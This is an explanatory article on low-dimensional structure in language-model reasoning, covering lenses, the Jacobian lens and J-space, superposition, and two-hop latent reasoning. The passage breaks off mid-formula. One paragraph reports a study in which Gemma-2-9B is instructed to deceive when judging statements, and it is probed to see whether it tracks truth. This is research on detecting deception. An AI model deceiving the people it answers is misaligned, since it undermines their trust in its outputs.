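# Low-Dimensional Structure of Reasoning Inside Language Models

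## Layers, directions and dimensions

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. Models often correctly answer questions that need several steps of inference without writing any of the steps down, so the network must carry the intermediate results internally. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, have investigated where these results are located, whether they correspond to words, and how much of the network's internal state they occupy. The central study on the subject, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), argues that a small, changing set of word-like directions carries much of the unwritten reasoning in Anthropic's Claude models. Other groups, using other methods, describe small subspaces or narrow curved paths.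 All of these findings can be called "low-dimensional", but the term refers to three different mathematical properties.

The running example is a prompt from Gurnee and colleagues: "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The correct continuation is "8". To produce it, the model has to infer an animal that the prompt never names and then recall how many legs it has, which makes this a two-hop question. The unwritten concept, "spider", is called the intermediate.

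### From text to the next word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word here is one token, the prompt has eleven positions. At each position the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At the start, the vector at "webs" encodes little more than which token it is.

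The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so that the position of "is" can receive something from "legs" and from "webs". The second part, a small network called an MLP, works on each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Both parts add their output to what is already there. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as a sum:

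stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Whatever a layer adds therefore stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. An activation is the value of the stream at one layer and one position.

After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the activation at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the model gets the answer right, "8" has the highest probability. The run from the prompt to the scores is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. To write more, the model appends that token to the text and runs again.

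### Why the number of layers limits unwritten reasoning

In the spider prompt, the second hop (retrieving the number of legs) depends on the first (identifying the animal as a spider), so the first must happen in an earlier layer. Louapre (2026), in *J-Space*, ran a close variant of the prompt through Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, and applied the unembedding to the activations at intermediate layers. "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

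Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but it adds no layers and so doesn't raise the limit. A chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes out before its answer, allows more steps. Once the model has written "The animal is a spider", those tokens enter at the first layer, and the model can use every layer again for the next step.

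In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested the limit on a task that requires serial work. The model gets a list of rearrangements of five objects and must find the single rearrangement that results from doing them all in order. Small models that wrote down the running result solved every length from 8 to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps. Models trained to answer directly did well only on short lists, and the length at which they failed grew with the number of layers. On competition problems from MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the written reasoning lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by between 52 and 82 percentage points.

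The number of steps that fit into one pass is harder to determine, because each layer contains many elementary operations in sequence. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) count these operations along the longest path between one readable token and the next. At maximum prompt length, their upper bounds for the Gemma 3 family range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the prompt length adds only 20 operations to the largest model's bound. These bounds apply to the architecture, and a trained model may perform far fewer useful steps.

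The general theorems give even looser bounds. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) is motivated by Chen, Peng and Wu's proof that a model with L layers must fail to compose L functions once the problem is large enough. Even for two layers, the problem has to be extremely large before the proof guarantees failure. The proof therefore shows that a limit exists, but researchers have to find it by experiment. Two-hop problems are well within the limit for a model with dozens of layers.

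### Concepts as directions

There is no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream to rise whenever spiders are at issue. Elhage and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that one could rotate the entire space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, and have a model that behaves identically. No single coordinate is special, then, but a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the coordinates, survives the rotation.

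On this view, an activation is a weighted sum of directions, such as those for "spider", "legs" and "a number comes next". In the classic example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". An engineering argument for this view is that each layer begins by multiplying the stream by a matrix, which can pick out a direction in one step.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong claim; for example, several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim has plenty of support, although whether a model represents a feature as a direction can depend on how researchers define the feature. In a model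 trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black discs from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but classifiers for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also calls the strong claim almost certainly false for transformers, while accepting directions as a good approximation for some concepts.

A space with 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it has room for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between the features. This is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all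 the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, it represented extra features at oblique angles, because two features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. A final step that sets negative values to zero filtered out small amounts of interference.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how many dimensions a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once and a simple weighted sum must recover each one to within a fixed error. They show that a number proportional to k² log m is enough and prove that it cannot be much smaller. For fixed k, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions required.

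A toy case small enough to check by hand has three dimensions and five concepts:

| Concept | Direction |
|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0, 0) |
| ant | (0, 1, 0) |
| web | (0, 0, 1) |
| legs | (1, 1, 1) |
| eight | (1, 2, 3) |

Two units of spider and one of legs make (3, 1, 1), but so do three units of spider, one of ant and one of web. The coordinates alone therefore don't determine which of these concepts are present. If every activation contains only one or two of them, in positive amounts, then this one must contain spider and legs, because no other pair gives (3, 1, 1).

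Crosstalk causes errors when we measure the amount of spider. Multiplying (3, 1, 1) by the spider direction coordinate by coordinate and adding the results gives 3, but the true amount is 2. The result is too high because legs points partly in the same direction as spider. Measuring with (1, −1, 0) instead gives the correct 2. Legs doesn't affect this measurement, but ant or eight would make it wrong if either were present. The best vector for reading a concept can therefore differ from the direction that represents it. Garg and colleagues base their proof on this distinction.

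### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

In the strictest sense, activations are low-dimensional if they lie in a small linear subspace, which is the set of all combinations of a few fixed directions. If only the amounts of spider and ant varied in the toy model, every activation would lie in one flat plane, and two numbers would describe each activation. The two directions would be the same for every prompt, so a researcher could find them once and then delete them from the activations on any prompt.

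Low intrinsic dimension is a weaker property. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position locally on a surface that may curve. The days of the week on their circle need one coordinate, the angle, though the circle spans a plane. Lee and colleagues also list models that place numbers along a spiral when they add. A curve needs only one coordinate but can span any number of linear dimensions. For example, no plane contains the curve (t, t², t³), and each further term, such as t⁴ or t⁵, adds another linear dimension. Low intrinsic dimension is therefore not evidence that the points lie in a small subspace.

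With all five concepts in play, the toy model is low-dimensional only in a third sense: each activation is a sparse combination, a sum of a few vectors from a larger collection. Five concepts make ten possible pairs, and each pair sweeps out a flat wedge with its tip at the origin. Two amounts specify an activation within its wedge, but the ten wedges together span all three dimensions, so a method that looks for a subspace would find nothing smaller than the full space. Adding points from two wedges can also give a point outside every wedge, whereas sums of points in a subspace stay in it. For example, adding one unit of eight to (3, 1, 1) gives (4, 3, 4), which no two of the concepts can produce in positive amounts.

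Gurnee and colleagues' main claim is about sparse combinations of directions. They use a method called the Jacobian lens to find one direction for each word in the vocabulary. These directions outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and may span all of it, but the definition usually allows at most 25 in any one activation. Removing such content takes more work than deleting a subspace, because the researcher has to identify the directions in use separately for each activation.

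### Reading out, removing, replacing

Suppose a researcher suspects that the model reaches "8" by way of "spider". The least invasive test is a probe. The researcher collects activations from many prompts, some of which imply a spider, and fits a simple classifier or direction that separates those prompts from the rest. If the probe works on new prompts, the activations contain information about whether a prompt implies a spider.

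Ablation goes further and removes the direction. If the model then fails, it depended on something the researcher removed, though possibly not the information about the spider. In the toy model, deleting the spider direction from (3, 1, 1) leaves (0, 1, 1), which also removes part of the legs component. A useful ablation therefore includes a control that removes the same number of random directions. If the model still succeeds, it may have used the deleted direction before the ablation, because it may have another way to compute the answer.

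Replacement swaps one concept for another, or transplants an activation from another run. Barez and colleagues treat ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary and transplantation as a test of whether it is sufficient. Replacement has the advantage of testing a specific prediction. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from giving "8" as the number of legs on a spider, but few would make it answer "6", as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept of a spider with that of an ant.

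Probes are easy to run and often accurate, but their accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the information they find. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. A probe could tell from BERT's final activations whether a word began a phrase, with 85% accuracy against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting 36 directions left no linear probe able to beat that guess, yet BERT's accuracy at predicting words barely changed, from 94.0% to 94.2%. With the target word hidden, as in BERT's training, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy by less than one point. Removing detailed part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. However, deleting the same number of random directions, 585, already lowered it to 56%, so the whole drop can't be attributed to losing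 part-of-speech information.

Such results are unsurprising because the residual stream is additive. Information that an early layer used can remain in the stream long after its last use, and a probe will find it. A probe will also pick up anything that merely correlates with its target.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found the same gap inside a single successful probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to deceive when judging factual statements true or false, and the probe tracked whether the statements were true. They broke the model's activations into sparse sums of learned features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by influence on the model's answer. Two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both measures flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed.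 Ablating features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

A probe's failure to find information doesn't prove that the information is absent, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, even though transplanting those activations changed the model's answer. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from activations at the objects' positions, but transplanting them did not change the answer.

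## Reading the words a model is disposed to say

A researcher can train a probe to detect whether a model has reached the concept "spider" in its reasoning, but must first guess that spiders matter. Methods called lenses make this guess unnecessary by turning an activation, such as one from a middle layer, into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct faults in two earlier lenses.

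### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens dates from 2020. In the last step of a forward pass, the model normalises the activation, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size, and then applies the unembedding matrix W_U and softmax, the formula that turns scores (logits) into probabilities. The logit lens does the same to an activation h from any earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

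Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this amounts to assuming the later layers add nothing to the stream. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the resulting predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer.

The shortcut depends on the middle layers using the same directions for the same concepts as the last layer, which many models don't do. In two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was biased toward some words regardless of the text, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the same measure of bias is 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large model in the Pythia family. They also found that the directions in which activations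 vary most differ more between layers that are farther apart.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a matrix A and a constant vector b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

Training adjusts A and b, but not the model, until the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. KL divergence measures the mismatch and is zero when the two distributions are identical. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens.

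This objective is poorly suited to finding intermediates. If activations that contain "spider" usually lead to "8" in the training text, the best tuned lens converts "spider" directly into "8". Gurnee and colleagues observed this on a two-hop prompt with the intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" further down the list. In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b, which is the same for every prompt, so a lens can evidently predict text fairly well while barely using the activation.

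### Measuring the effect of a nudge

The J-lens replaces the trained matrix with a measured one. Adding a tiny vector to the activation at layer l and position t shifts the final-layer activations at position t and every later position. If the vector is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and the matrix of proportions is called the Jacobian. In a stream with d dimensions, the Jacobian is a d × d matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the change in final coordinate i per unit of change in coordinate j at layer l.

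The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, which is an advantage for some purposes. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) changes how the derivative treats parts of the network to obtain a Jacobian for a single input that almost exactly reproduces the model's prediction on that input. This matrix describes one computation very well, but it mixes a concept with its role in that prompt. For example, strengthening "spider" should raise the score of "8" in "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", but not in an article about pest control. In both texts, though, strengthening "spider" plausibly makes the word "spider" more likely to appear, immediately or later on.

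Gurnee and colleagues isolate this shared part by averaging. They take 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to a model's training data, and average the Jacobians over all the sequences and over the pairs of a source position t and a target position t′ at or after it. Each layer gets one matrix:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, t, and t′ ≥ t

The readout uses this matrix as a substitute for all the layers still to come:

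J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

The highest-ranked words are those that the activation disposes the model to say, on average over many contexts. If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that J_l is the identity at the last layer, so the two lenses give the same result there.

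The derivative includes later target positions because models often retrieve information before they use it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although that word is very unlikely to come next. A derivative that covered only the next word would give "basketball" little weight there.

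The software works backwards from the final layer, with one backward pass for each of that layer's d coordinates. Huang and Wang (2026) note in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* that the code sums over target positions and averages only over source positions, which the formula does not show. Every pair of positions therefore gets equal weight. The sum also makes J_l larger than an average would, but this has almost no effect on the readout because the normalisation step removes differences in overall size.

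A derivative describes tiny changes, but the lens multiplies J_l by the whole activation, which introduces errors. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) estimated these errors in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They found that the errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output, and they attribute the lens's failure in early layers to these errors.

### A worked example

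An example with a two-dimensional stream and three words shows both problems that J_l has to solve. The words have these vectors in the unembedding:

| Word | Unembedding vector |
|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) |
| eight | (0, 1) |
| legs | (0.6, 0.6) |

The activation at a middle layer is h = (1, 2). Suppose this layer stores the two main concepts in reverse order, with "eight" in the first coordinate and "spider" in the second. The activation then contains two units of "spider" and one of "eight", so a good lens should rank "spider" first. But the logit lens multiplies h directly by the unembedding vectors and gives "eight" the highest score.

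Now take two texts. Text A asks how many legs the animal has, and text B asks how many wings. In both, a unit nudge to the first coordinate shifts the final activation by (0, 1). A unit nudge to the second coordinate, meaning more spider, shifts it by (1, 2) in text A, which raises "spider" a little and "eight" a lot. In text B it shifts the final activation by (1, −2), because the more the animal seems to be a spider, the less likely it is to have eight wings. These shifts are the columns of the two Jacobians:

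- Text A: rows (0, 1) and (1, 2)
- Text B: rows (0, 1) and (1, −2)
- Average: rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

Multiplying h by the averaged matrix gives (2, 1), and the unembedding vectors then give the scores in the last row below. Normalisation would only rescale the vectors here, so it can't change the ranking.

| Method | Vector | spider | eight | legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 2) | 1 | **2** | 1.8 |
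| Jacobian of text A alone | (2, 5) | 2 | **5** | 4.2 |
| J-lens | (2, 1) | **2** | 1 | 1.8 |

The Jacobian of text A corrects for the swapped coordinates but still puts "eight" first, because it includes the step from spider to the number of legs. Averaging over the two texts keeps the correction, which applies to both, and cancels that step. After softmax, the J-lens gives "spider" 46%, "legs" 37% and "eight" 17%. In practice, averaging usually dilutes such a step rather than cancelling it completely. If one text in a thousand asks about a spider's legs, its step to "eight" gets a thousandth of the weight in the average.

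### What survives the average

An average of matrices need not resemble any of them. In four open models, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found that the averaged Jacobian differs visibly from the Jacobians of single prompts. They therefore asked which directions the averaging favours. For a direction v of length one, they show that the length of J_l v is a product of three factors:

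- the average size of the response at the final layer when the activation moves along v;
- the consistency of this response across later token positions, from 0 to 1;
- its consistency across contexts, also from 0 to 1.

In the example above, nudging the spider coordinate produces a response of length √5 ≈ 2.24 in each text. The averaged response has length 1, so the consistency across contexts is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. A direction whose effect reversed completely from one text to the next would score zero and not appear in the lens, however strongly the model used it.

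Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory by training two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables. They varied how long a variable kept its value, how fast it cycled, and how often an extra signal inverted its meaning. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in almost every network. This evidence comes only from toy models, but it fits the design of the J-lens, which should pick up the topic of a passage more readily than grammatical details that change with every word. None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v, so a direction can be prominent in the lens and still account for very little of the variation in the stream.

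How the J-lens relates to the tuned lens is less settled. Yan and colleagues show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), J_l would equal the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression that predicts present and future final activations from h. The J-lens would then be a fitted predictor, much like the tuned lens. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The two lenses also have different targets, since the tuned lens is fitted only to the next token.

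The reviewer explains the difference more intuitively. A regression picks up everything that tends to accompany "basketball", including whatever the later layers usually compute from it. A derivative captures only the effect of slightly more "basketball", a change too small to trigger further inferences in the later layers. This explanation fits the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the answer, but nobody has yet shown how much of the difference it accounts for.

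### From word scores to the J-space

Before normalisation, the score of a word is the product of the activation with a fixed vector, the J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes it as

v_word = J_lᵀ u_word

where u_word is the word's unembedding vector, adjusted for the fixed part of the final normalisation, and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. In the worked example, the J-lens vector for "spider" is (0, 1), which is indeed where the middle layer stores spider. Among all directions of the same length, v_word is also the one that raises the word's score fastest on average over contexts, at least for small steps.

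Gurnee and colleagues use these vectors for both reading and writing. They look for a concept by computing its score, as with a probe, but without needing labelled examples. They add a concept by adding its vector to the activation, and remove one by ablating its vector. They can also exchange the amounts of two concepts, and this coordinate swap changed "8" to "6" in the spider prompt. Using the same vector for reading and writing is only an approximation because of crosstalk.

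A ranking of scores also doesn't reliably show what an activation contains, because J-lens vectors for related words overlap. In the three-dimensional toy model used earlier to explain superposition, the activation (3, 1, 1) consisted of two units of spider, (1, 0, 0), and one of legs, (1, 1, 1). Scoring it against each direction gives spider 3, legs 5 and eight 8. Eight ranks first because its vector, (1, 2, 3), is long, even though the activation doesn't contain it.

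To list the concepts present in an activation, Gurnee and colleagues look for a small set of J-lens vectors whose weighted sum, with no negative weights, is close to the activation. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they use a greedy algorithm called gradient pursuit. It picks the vector that best matches the activation, adjusts its weight, subtracts the weighted vector, and looks for the vector that best matches the remainder. After each new pick, it readjusts the weights of all the vectors chosen so far, and it stops after k vectors.

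A greedy search can choose the wrong vector. With all five toy directions scaled to the same length, it correctly picks spider first, which leaves (0, 1, 1). It then picks eight instead of legs, because eight is the best match for that remainder. About 2.6 units of spider and 0.4 of eight come close to (3, 1, 1), and an algorithm limited to two vectors would return that combination. A decomposition of a real activation is likewise one good approximation among several, and a word on the list may be there in place of a related one.

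The J-space is the set of all points that such a combination can produce exactly. For one choice of k words, the nonnegative combinations of their vectors form a cone with its tip at the origin, like the flat wedges in the toy model. The J-space is the union of the cones for every choice of k words. The usual limit, k = 25, is based on how many vectors Gurnee and colleagues found to be meaningfully active at once, though they describe the exact value as somewhat arbitrary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this limit gives about 10^100 cones.

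The J-space is low-dimensional only in the sense that each point in it combines just a few J-lens vectors. Despite its name, it is not a small linear subspace. In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens vectors do lie in a smaller subspace, but the readouts there are mostly noise.

An activation's J-space component is the point of the J-space nearest to it, and the rest of the activation is its non-J-space component. To compare versions of the J-space built from different vocabularies or Jacobians, Gurnee and colleagues propose measuring how far real activations lie from each version. Two versions count as close if these distances are nearly the same, even when the versions have no vectors in common.

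### How the lenses compare

A fair test of a lens needs prompts for which the intermediate is known in advance. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of these prompts: two-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with an order of operations, poetry, and typing errors. In each prompt, the intermediate is a single-token word that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. They chose one position per prompt and counted the intermediate as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k words at that position in any layer. They combined the results for many values of k into one score, which equals 1 if the lens always ranks the intermediate first.

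The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the token after the position being read is a full stop or a line break, so a method trained to predict the next token recovers little else.

Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from earlier layers. On the "Mars" prompt, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the logit lens showed word fragments until 58% of the way through the network, and then "Mars" and "red". *J-Space* reports the same pattern for Gemma 3 4B. The J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. In later layers the logit lens is often good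 enough, and Gurnee and colleagues still call it very useful in practice.

A lens could list the right word even if its vector for that word isn't the direction the model uses, so they also compared the lenses by intervention. On two-hop questions, deleting the J-lens vector for the intermediate changed the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as deleting the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. Swapping coordinates with J-lens vectors also produced the answer that fits the new intermediate substantially more often, in all three sizes of Claude they tested. These results matter more than the readouts because a lens built from effects on words is bound to have some connection with words, even if its vectors aren't directions on which the answer to a different question depends.

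The lens needed little data. With 10 sequences it beat both older lenses, and increasing the sample to 1,000 improved it modestly. The method relies on averaging over contexts, and a single sequence of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of source and target positions, so even a small sample averages over many uses of the stream. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts. The reviewer's team also built a lens for a 397-billion-parameter model from four prompts, in about an hour on eight processors.

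Gurnee and colleagues tried many other versions of the recipe, such as taking medians instead of means, holding the attention patterns fixed, and dropping unusual positions from the average. Most of these changes made little difference, though holding attention fixed can strengthen the vectors' effects on the output. For Sonnet 4.5, they take the derivative at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes adds noise to the readouts.

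The choice of target positions seems to matter more. According to the reviewer, versions restricted to a single token only mildly outperform the logit lens on the six sets. Yan and colleagues used the same six kinds of task in Qwen3-8B and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate reached the top ten. The standard lens averaged 18.7. Using only pairs with the same source and target position lowered this to 17.1, and using only pairs with different positions lowered it to 15.0, so both kinds contribute. A few pairs of positions account for most of the total effect, and a lens built from the strongest 20% of pairs scored 22.1, better than the full average. This filtering did not help on two-hop questions.

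Models that process images need a larger change. Image tokens usually far outnumber text tokens, so they would dominate a lens built from a plain average. Huang and Wang therefore average image, text and formatting tokens separately, then combine the averages. When they read activations that represent an image, they also subtract the mean activation over a set of ordinary photographs, because otherwise the same uninformative words rank highest for every picture.

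Gurnee and colleagues compared each lens's top word and probabilities with the model's next-token prediction at each layer. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The J-lens does poorly on this measure for two reasons. It counts effects on all later positions, so a word that the model may say ten tokens from now competes with the next one. It also averages away the steps that depend on the current prompt, which often determine the next word. In the worked example, the Jacobian of text A alone put "eight" first, so it was a better guide than the J-lens to what the model would say next, though a worse guide to what the activation contained.

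## Two-hop questions: finding and replacing the unwritten step

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without taking both steps. If "spins webs", "legs" and "eight" often occur together in its training text, it may link them directly and never represent a spider. Finding "spider" in a readout doesn't rule out this direct link, because the model could represent a spider without using it to answer. Researchers therefore had to show that models combine facts without writing anything down, and that the intermediate answer helps produce the final one.

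### Earlier evidence for unwritten steps

One way to exclude shortcuts is to filter the questions. A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born may answer "the United States" without inferring the year, either because it read the actor's name and the country in the same documents or because it guessed a country that is often the answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together during training.

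Another way is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes giving models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, extra training on made-up facts. No earlier text could have linked these facts to an answer. The models failed to combine two made-up facts, but they could succeed when one of the two was real. Models can therefore combine facts without writing out the intermediate step, but knowing both facts doesn't guarantee that they will.

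Other researchers looked inside the network for the cause of the failures. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues improved performance on multi-hop questions by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones, according to *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The earlier paper's title suggests that too few layers may remain for the second hop by the time the intermediate appears. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) cites *Hopping Too Late* and a 2024 study by Li and colleagues as tracing the failures to intermediates that don't propagate far enough. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced a successful case in one of the company's models, which went from Dallas to the unwritten intermediate, Texas, and then to Austin, the state capital.

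Arithmetic avoids some of the trouble with memorised facts, but it allows shortcuts of its own. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model on chains of additions and subtractions in which each line used the result of the line before. The model trained on chains of at most five steps. It solved every test problem of up to that length, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems. By transplanting activations, the researchers found that each result formed at the end of its own line and then moved to the next line in a higher layer. The model failed completely when they restricted attention to the current line.

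A different model, trained on data with shuffled lines, got only about 40% of five-step problems right. It had learned to string the numbers together in a single sum. This shortcut works for m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11, b = z + 22, because 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 gives the correct answer, 22. If the middle line is z = 11 − m, the correct answer is still 22, but the shortcut gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44. On five-step problems with the lines in their natural order, the model's accuracy was 92% when no line subtracted a variable and 20% when one line did.

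GPT-4o had the same weakness. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the lines subtracted a variable, and it did better on nine-step problems without such lines. So a correct answer to a long chain is poor evidence that a model computed each step.

### How many steps models manage

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) shows that accuracy depends heavily on where the model gets the facts. It tested the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with reasoning switched off, on questions built from chains of one to six Wikidata facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. The researchers counted only chains whose individual facts the model had already answered correctly,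 so the errors can't be explained by the model not knowing those facts.

The same models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Every entity had an invented name, so the models could not rely on memory, and the prompt also contained sixteen decoy chains. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop questions. At six hops, accuracy fell to 29% for Kimi, the best of the three. When the prompt used real names, so that the models could use both memory and the prompt, accuracy at six hops was 36 to 71%.

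But the number of hops is only a rough measure of difficulty. Detkov and colleagues also listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked for a point exactly two connections from a given start. The three models succeeded only 9 to 40% of the time, though they had scored perfectly on two-fact chains in the prompt. Unlike a step in a chain of facts, which has one continuation, a point in a network can have several neighbours, and the model also has to exclude points that connect directly to the start.

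Two groups trained small models from scratch to find out why models combine recalled facts so badly. One of them, Karmim and colleagues, invented 100,000 people with attributes such as a birthday, a university, a friend and an enemy. They trained the model on single facts about everyone, but on combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only some people. In the best condition, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about the people whose combined facts had appeared in training. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% in every condition, even where the model could recall 97% of the single facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions remained at chance for both sets of people. They conclude that the model had learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable method of combining facts. They leave open whether ordinary text, in which related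 facts often occur close together, gives large models the exposure that their small ones lacked.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, located a similar failure in an eight-layer model trained on symbols. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in training both alone and within other two-hop questions, but it stayed near chance if that fact had appeared only alone. The intermediate formed correctly by layer 5 in both cases. But when a fact appeared only alone in training, the lower layers always retrieved the answer, so the upper layers learned only to convert that answer into output and couldn't use an intermediate to look up the fact. Running the activations through the same layers twice largely fixed the problem, because the layers that retrieve the first fact could then retrieve the second as well.

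Planning problems, in which the prompt contains everything needed, allow somewhat longer chains. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star-shaped networks, with several branches of equal length leading out from a centre. Given the end point of one branch, the model had to name the first point on that branch, which requires tracing the whole path internally. A small transformer learned to trace up to three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B traced up to five, and GPT-5.4 traced up to seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt. These limits are generous, since a model passed a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

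The models had more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. Those trained only on six-, seven- or eight-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could then solve some eight-step ones. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on easy and hard problems together learned to plan at least 15 steps almost perfectly. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that such training extends unwritten reasoning, though not indefinitely. So the architecture allows longer chains of reasoning than models usually learn by themselves.

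### Exchanging two concepts in an activation

None of these accuracy figures reveals which route a model took to a particular answer. To test that, Gurnee and colleagues replace the intermediate and check whether the answer changes to match. Their tool is the coordinate swap. For an activation h and two concepts, the swap is

h_new = h + V(s(c) − c), with c = V†h

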